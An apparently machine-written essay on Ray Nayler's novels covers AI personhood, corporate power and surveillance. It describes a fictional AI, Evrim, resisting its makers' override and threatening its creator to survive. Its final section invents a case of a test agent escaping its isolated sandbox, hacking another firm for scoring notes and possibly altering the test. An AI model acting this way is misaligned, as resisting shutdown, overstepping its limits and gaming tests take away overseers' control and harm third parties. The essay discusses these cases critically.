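When Rustem drove the freighter into the yacht, he wronged the people who died and the company that owned the ship. Though few people would add the freighter to that list, taking control of a neural network also wrongs the network if it has experiences and purposes of its own, much as drugging a person and directing their movements wrongs that person. Evrim makes this claim directly: "I am alive. I have a right to defend my life."

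The law in the novel recognises degrees between the two cases. The robot monks on Con Dao score about 0.5 on the fictional Shchegolev Scale of consciousness, which gives them roughly the rights of a pet, including protection from abuse and a humane end. By that standard, taking over a monk would be worse than taking over a crane but not as bad as taking over Evrim. However, a hacker has to know the score before he starts. Tzer Island's *The Mountain in the Sea by Ray Nayler* (2022) raises the question of whether even the slave ship might be conscious, which Rustem seems never to have asked about his freighters.

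Rustem's treatment of Evrim is also more morally questionable than it looks. He explored Evrim's mind for weeks without consent, then altered it without asking by entering the code that destroyed the portal. Evrim welcomes the result, which helps to excuse him, but he couldn't have known that in advance. His motives are also mixed. TV Tropes stresses that he won't destroy something so beautiful, but beauty would be an equally good reason to spare an object, and only his belief that Evrim is somebody gives him a reason to set Evrim free.

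Closing the portal shuts out DIANIMA too. Evrim no longer responds to the company's override, and tells Ha that Evrim's creator will die if she threatens Evrim's life. A reader may object that somebody should be able to stop a powerful new mind that turns out to be dangerous, and that one hacker had no right to decide otherwise for everyone. Rustem's best defence is that the portal worked for whoever found it, so DIANIMA could not keep its own control without leaving a way in for the next client. Nayler makes the choice easier than it should be by giving Evrim a gentle character, since closing the portal for a crueller android would look reckless.

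### The weakest of the three storylines

Tzer Island recommends the novel but calls Rustem's subplot "less successful" than the other two. Speculiction's reviewer found Rustem so lightly sketched that they sometimes wondered whether he was an android himself. Szremski wanted more of the inner worlds of all the main characters, including Rustem, which is a pointed complaint about a book that quotes Nagel. Aynur is even less developed. Horton suspects that she is there partly to give Rustem someone to explain his ideas to, and after that she mainly serves the plot by being murdered.

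Some of Rustem's flatness is deliberate. He forgets to eat and drink while he works, which SuperSummary interprets as a sign that mastering machines has made him more like one. This reading explains his early coldness, but not why his conversion depends so heavily on a stranger's speeches.

Rustem can reach Evrim, and he is the only character who has to decide whether an AI needs protecting from him. Eiko's chapters can't raise that question, because the AI on the *Sea Wolf* only ever threatens people, and the captives would be right to break it if they could get to it.

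## Corporate power, surveillance and Nayler's view of AI

DIANIMA owns the company that enslaves Eiko, and it built the mind that Rustem enters. Szremski calls it a "nation-state-like conglomerate", whose products range from the artificial brains of fishing vessels to the point-fives prescribed to lonely people. It also governs Con Dao, where nobody can vote it out.

### How DIANIMA runs Con Dao

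The company's head, Mínervudóttir-Chan, suspects that the octopuses could help her build a better mind than Evrim's, and the people of the fishing villages were in the way. DIANIMA expelled them by force, according to Szremski. The 2022 Kirkus review puts "resettled" in quotation marks. In BookBrowse's excerpt from the novel, a former dive-shop owner who made his living leading dives around Con Dao goes home to a small apartment in Ho Chi Minh City. DIANIMA's "generous compensation" is running out, and he has found nothing to do next.

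DIANIMA kills outsiders who set foot on the islands and has ordered Ha's death if she tries to leave, according to Kirkus Reviews. Altantsetseg's drones help Ha do her work and also help keep her prisoner. Publishers Weekly notes that Altantsetseg uses them both to observe the octopuses and to keep away rivals who want to profit from Ha's research.

DIANIMA does some good on Con Dao. Poaching there began long before the company arrived, as Metaphorosis Reviews points out. The company's drones keep out the fleets that have emptied the rest of the sea, and robot monks look after the turtles. But the wildlife is safe only while the company has a use for the octopuses, and the islanders had no say in whether that use was worth losing their homes.

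The *Sea Wolf* is further from head office. Traffickers supply the captives, guards hold them, an AI runs the ship and a subsidiary owns it, so nobody at DIANIMA has to meet Eiko or learn his name. Rustem's client also keeps her distance, using a mask and the skills of a go-between. Gourlay describes a world in which rivals probe governments and corporations while hackers are murdered. Rustem learns of Aynur's death from the person paying him.

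Nayler has made a moral argument about environmental damage that also bears on this distance. He told Liptak that someone who walks past a dying stranger is responsible for the death only if they saw the stranger. People burning coal in the 1950s didn't understand what it would do, he said, but people now do. Applied to DIANIMA, the argument would excuse an executive who honestly didn't know about the captives, but it would also give executives a reason not to ask. An executive who buys a fishing company and reads only its accounts has chosen not to know, and is responsible at least for that choice.

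### Surveillance capitalism and plain coercion

The American scholar Shoshana Zuboff popularised the term "surveillance capitalism" in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). In her account, a company offers people a service and records what they do with it. It uses some of the data to improve the service and the rest, which Zuboff calls "behavioural surplus", to predict what people will do next. It sells these predictions to other businesses. Since the surest way to predict behaviour is to shape it, the company then starts to steer people. One of her examples is the phone game *Pokémon Go*, whose makers charged shops and restaurants for drawing players to their premises.

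The point-fives come closest to this. A companion that knows what a lonely person wants to hear could gather intimate data and nudge its owner towards almost any purchase. But Nayler is more interested in how such a companion affects loneliness. Hedges recalls that Ha eventually smashes the device that gave her a virtual relationship. Evrim's origins fit half of the definition, because DIANIMA used the map of Deniz's brain as raw material for a product but wasn't trying to predict or steer Deniz's behaviour.

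The *Sea Wolf* also collects data constantly, through sensors that pick up everything the crew say. But it sells no predictions, and it does not need to nudge the crew, who are forced labourers, because it controls their food. A law against selling personal data might restrain the makers of point-fives, but it would not help Eiko, who needs an inspector to come aboard.

Rustem's employers use espionage to gain access to one particular mind and have no interest in the habits of a whole population. Their power over him comes from knowing far more about him, including whom he has been seeing in Astrakhan, than he knows about them. Hedges calls the novel's world one of "total surveillance", which fits its mood, but the rich and powerful seem able to opt out.

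### Corporations as living things

Nayler's explanation for companies like DIANIMA starts from biology. He told Liptak that even the simplest organism acts now so that it can go on living later, unlike a rock, which rolls downhill without wanting to reach the bottom. When complex organisms such as people form organisations, those organisations start to behave the same way. Bureaucracies regulate themselves and work to keep themselves going, and corporations "fight for their own survival", as Nayler put it, even beyond the individuals who make them up. The organisation then changes the lives of the people who created it.

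Nayler had already told Blue Labyrinths that a state or a foreign ministry is an "entity" whose life consists of other lives, and that such entities fit inside one another like Russian dolls. The interviewer compared this to the octopus, whose arms act partly on their own while the head has some overall control. DIANIMA fits this picture well. Its drones sink a ship owned by its own subsidiary, and nothing suggests that the people in its fishing and research businesses know what the others are doing.

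This can sound mystical, but it doesn't require a company to have feelings. Take the two voyage plans from the first section, the gentler earning $200,000 and the harsher $240,000. Suppose two owners each stick to one plan for 25 voyages and spend all the profit on new ships at $1 million each:

gentler owner: 25 × $200,000 = $5 million, or five new ships;

harsher owner: 25 × $240,000 = $6 million, or six new ships.

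The harsher owner's share of the fleet grows, and if the new ships follow the same plans, it grows faster with every round. This can happen without anyone wanting a crueller industry. If a regulator made it more expensive to exhaust the crew than to rest them, the same process would favour the gentler owner.

The ship's AI is one part of a much larger arrangement. It pursues a profit target set by the fishing company, which has to satisfy DIANIMA, which has its own rivals. A kinder AI would help the captives aboard, but if profits fell, somebody further up would have a reason to change it back. The novelist Adrian Tchaikovsky reads the storyline this way in Five Books' *Books by Ray Nayler*, saying its point is what it shows about global capitalism in the novel's world.

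Comparing a corporation to an organism can excuse the people who run it. A director who signed an order could say that the corporation was fighting for its survival. But Con Dao's villagers lost their homes because Mínervudóttir-Chan wanted something under the water and made a plan to get it. The comparison explains why such a plan can outlast its maker, but not why she made hers. The novel develops her character enough for readers to hold her responsible.

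### The two feedback loops

Nayler told Hedges that Ha's story is the main narrative and that the other two are "sort of feedback loops" that show the consequences of certain kinds of decisions. He said one loop is positive and the other negative, but didn't say which was which.

On the obvious reading, "positive" means good, and Rustem's loop would be the positive one because he refuses to hand over the portal and Evrim goes free. Eiko's story, by contrast, shows what happens when owners treat people as equipment.

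Engineers, by contrast, call feedback positive if it enlarges a change, as in a bank run, and negative if it shrinks one, as with a thermostat, whether or not people like the result. Suppose something pushes a system 10 units away from normal. If each round of feedback adds half of the current gap, the gap grows to 15, then 22.5, then about 34. If each round removes half, the gap shrinks to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25.

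In this sense the labels are reversed. Eiko's loop is positive because when fish are scarce, owners exploit their crews harder and send ships into protected waters, which makes fish scarcer still. Rustem's is negative because his success as a hacker brings him a commission that finally makes him stop and close the way in. Nayler reads a lot of systems theory and may have had this meaning in mind, but he was speaking casually about decisions and their consequences, so he more likely meant the everyday one.

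On either reading, "feedback" may be the important word. Nayler also told Hedges that his characters move from alienation to involvement with others and responsibility for them. Ha has to decide whether the octopuses and Evrim are things to study or beings to whom she owes something, and the other plots show the same decision going well and badly. This shared decision would explain why Rustem and Eiko never need to meet. But neither man's story goes entirely well or badly. Rustem murders his client after his change of heart, and Eiko, who enforces the ship's orders in exchange for extra food, also keeps Son alive.

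### Neither scared nor hopeful

When Peper asked what scared him about technology and what gave him hope, Nayler first defined the human being as a "technological animal" that makes tools and changes along with them. He then quoted the French theorist Paul Virilio, who said that whoever invents the ship also invents the shipwreck. Nayler listed many other things that came with the ship, including the *Odyssey*, the settlement of the Pacific islands, the extinction of the dodo and the transatlantic slave trade. He argued that people can foresee a technology's effects in the near term, and at best the medium term. After that, in his view, the technology changes what people can do and think, and forecasts become worthless. He compared anyone who forecasts further ahead to a mastodon hunter describing the politics of a Caribbean pirate crew.

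"I'm not scared of AI or hopeful," Nayler said. He thought asking which he was made no more sense than asking the same about the printing press or the first alphabet. He still wanted better thinking about the future, to limit the damage that AI does to society and personal freedom in the short and medium term.

The two halves of this answer are compatible, since a government can forbid forced labour on automated ships without knowing what ships will be like in 300 years. The comparison with printing is more open to objection, because the press could not act by itself and people had centuries to adapt to it. Someone who fears that AI could permanently escape human control will reply that a mistake in the next ten years might determine the long-term outcome, and that uncertainty is a reason to take precautions. Nayler doesn't rule this out. In the same answer, he says that people keep inventing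 things that are "immediately beyond their control" and are doing so again.

### *Where the Axe Is Buried* and after

By 2025 Nayler sounded more worried, mostly about governments. In *Where the Axe Is Buried*, several countries have handed power to AI "prime ministers", which are supposed to make the hard decisions that politicians avoid. M. L. Clark, reviewing the novel for Strange Horizons, points out that these AIs only repackage the old systems. The novel also contains the clearest example in Nayler's fiction of a system that survives by replacing its parts. The president of an authoritarian Federation moves his mind into one new body after another and stages coups against his own government so that he can promise to correct its mistakes, and the public half knows this.

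Surveillance is also more sophisticated than on the *Sea Wolf*. Cosmic Log's *Dictators weaponize new technologies in fact and fiction* (2025) describes the novel's "choiceprint", which tracks people by matching surveillance data to their routines, such as which energy drink they buy. Some invented numbers show why this could work. In a city of a million people, suppose that one person in 100 buys a certain drink, one in 50 walks a certain route and one in 200 visits a certain bookshop. If these habits are unrelated, the number of people who share all three is

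1,000,000 × 1/100 × 1/50 × 1/200 = 1.

Real habits tend to occur together, so an actual system would need more of them, but it would not need a face or a name.

Nayler told Cosmic Log that those who hold such data are already trying to funnel people towards choices that benefit "structures of power". This is closer to Zuboff's account than anything in *The Mountain in the Sea*, except that the data holders gain obedience instead of sales. He also said that dictators sell each other spying technology and learn from each other faster than before. He has lived in authoritarian states for more than ten years, so his views on surveillance carry more weight than a novelist's usually would.

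Nayler is less consistent about whether such regimes can last. He told Cosmic Log that a ruler who is ruthless enough "can never lose power". That same spring, in Writer's Voice's *AI, Autocracy, and Afterlife* (2025), he said that dissatisfaction will "always eventually undermine autocracy". Perhaps he means that individual rulers can keep power while their systems slowly decay, but the president with the replaceable bodies was designed to rule out that hope.

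Nayler's view has changed mainly in emphasis since the Peper interview, when he was already concerned about personal freedom. He now calls his fiction a cautionary tale and hopes the book will look naive in 10 or 20 years. According to Cosmic Log, he still doesn't expect AI agents to turn into evil overlords. He recommends his short story "Muallim", in which villagers ask a robot teacher whether it is conscious and it replies that they should be asking whether it is useful to them as a society. He also likes the idea of "data sovereignty", a rule that data about a community has to benefit that community. When he discussed his latest novel with Bernardo (2026), he talked about Peter Kropotkin's *Mutual Aid* and generosity under terrible conditions, and didn't bring up AI.

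### When an AI exceeds its instructions

Most of this attributes the danger to owners and incentives. The *Sea Wolf* is cruel because cruelty is profitable, and the AI prime ministers serve systems that existed before them. On this view, people who want safer AI should concentrate on who owns it and what those owners reward.

An AI that exceeded its instructions would be hard to fit into that view. Suppose a company tests how well its AI agent can hack by giving it a few practice computers, isolated from the internet, and awarding points for each one it breaks into. The agent finds a way onto the internet and breaks into another firm's computers to look for notes on how the test is scored.

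The company in this invented case didn't ask for the break-in and gains nothing from it. It would also be a victim if the agent went on to change the test's settings on the company's own machines. The *Sea Wolf* never does anything like that to its owners.

A defender of Nayler's view could reasonably reply that the agent goes after the points because people built it to do well on tasks, and that a company in less of a hurry might have sealed the practice computers properly.

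Incentives could explain why the company took the risk, but not everything that followed. A company with excellent motives could run the same agent and get the same break-in if its engineers didn't know how to keep the agent within bounds. A new owner or a fine wouldn't solve that technical problem unless somebody also found a method that worked.

Nayler does imagine an AI that defies its makers. He told Blue Labyrinths that he wanted readers to feel uneasy about who that AI, Evrim, might become, and about the mistakes people might make in creating a mind. But Evrim is a person, or close to one, and resists DIANIMA to stay alive and free, while the AI captain of the fishing ship obeys. Neither is much like the agent in the invented test, which oversteps its limits while working on a task people have given it.

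If decent people bought the *Sea Wolf* and changed its objective to bringing the captives home, the novel's AI would probably do it, because it does what its owners reward. Owners of a real ship would also have to check that the AI was following the new objective.
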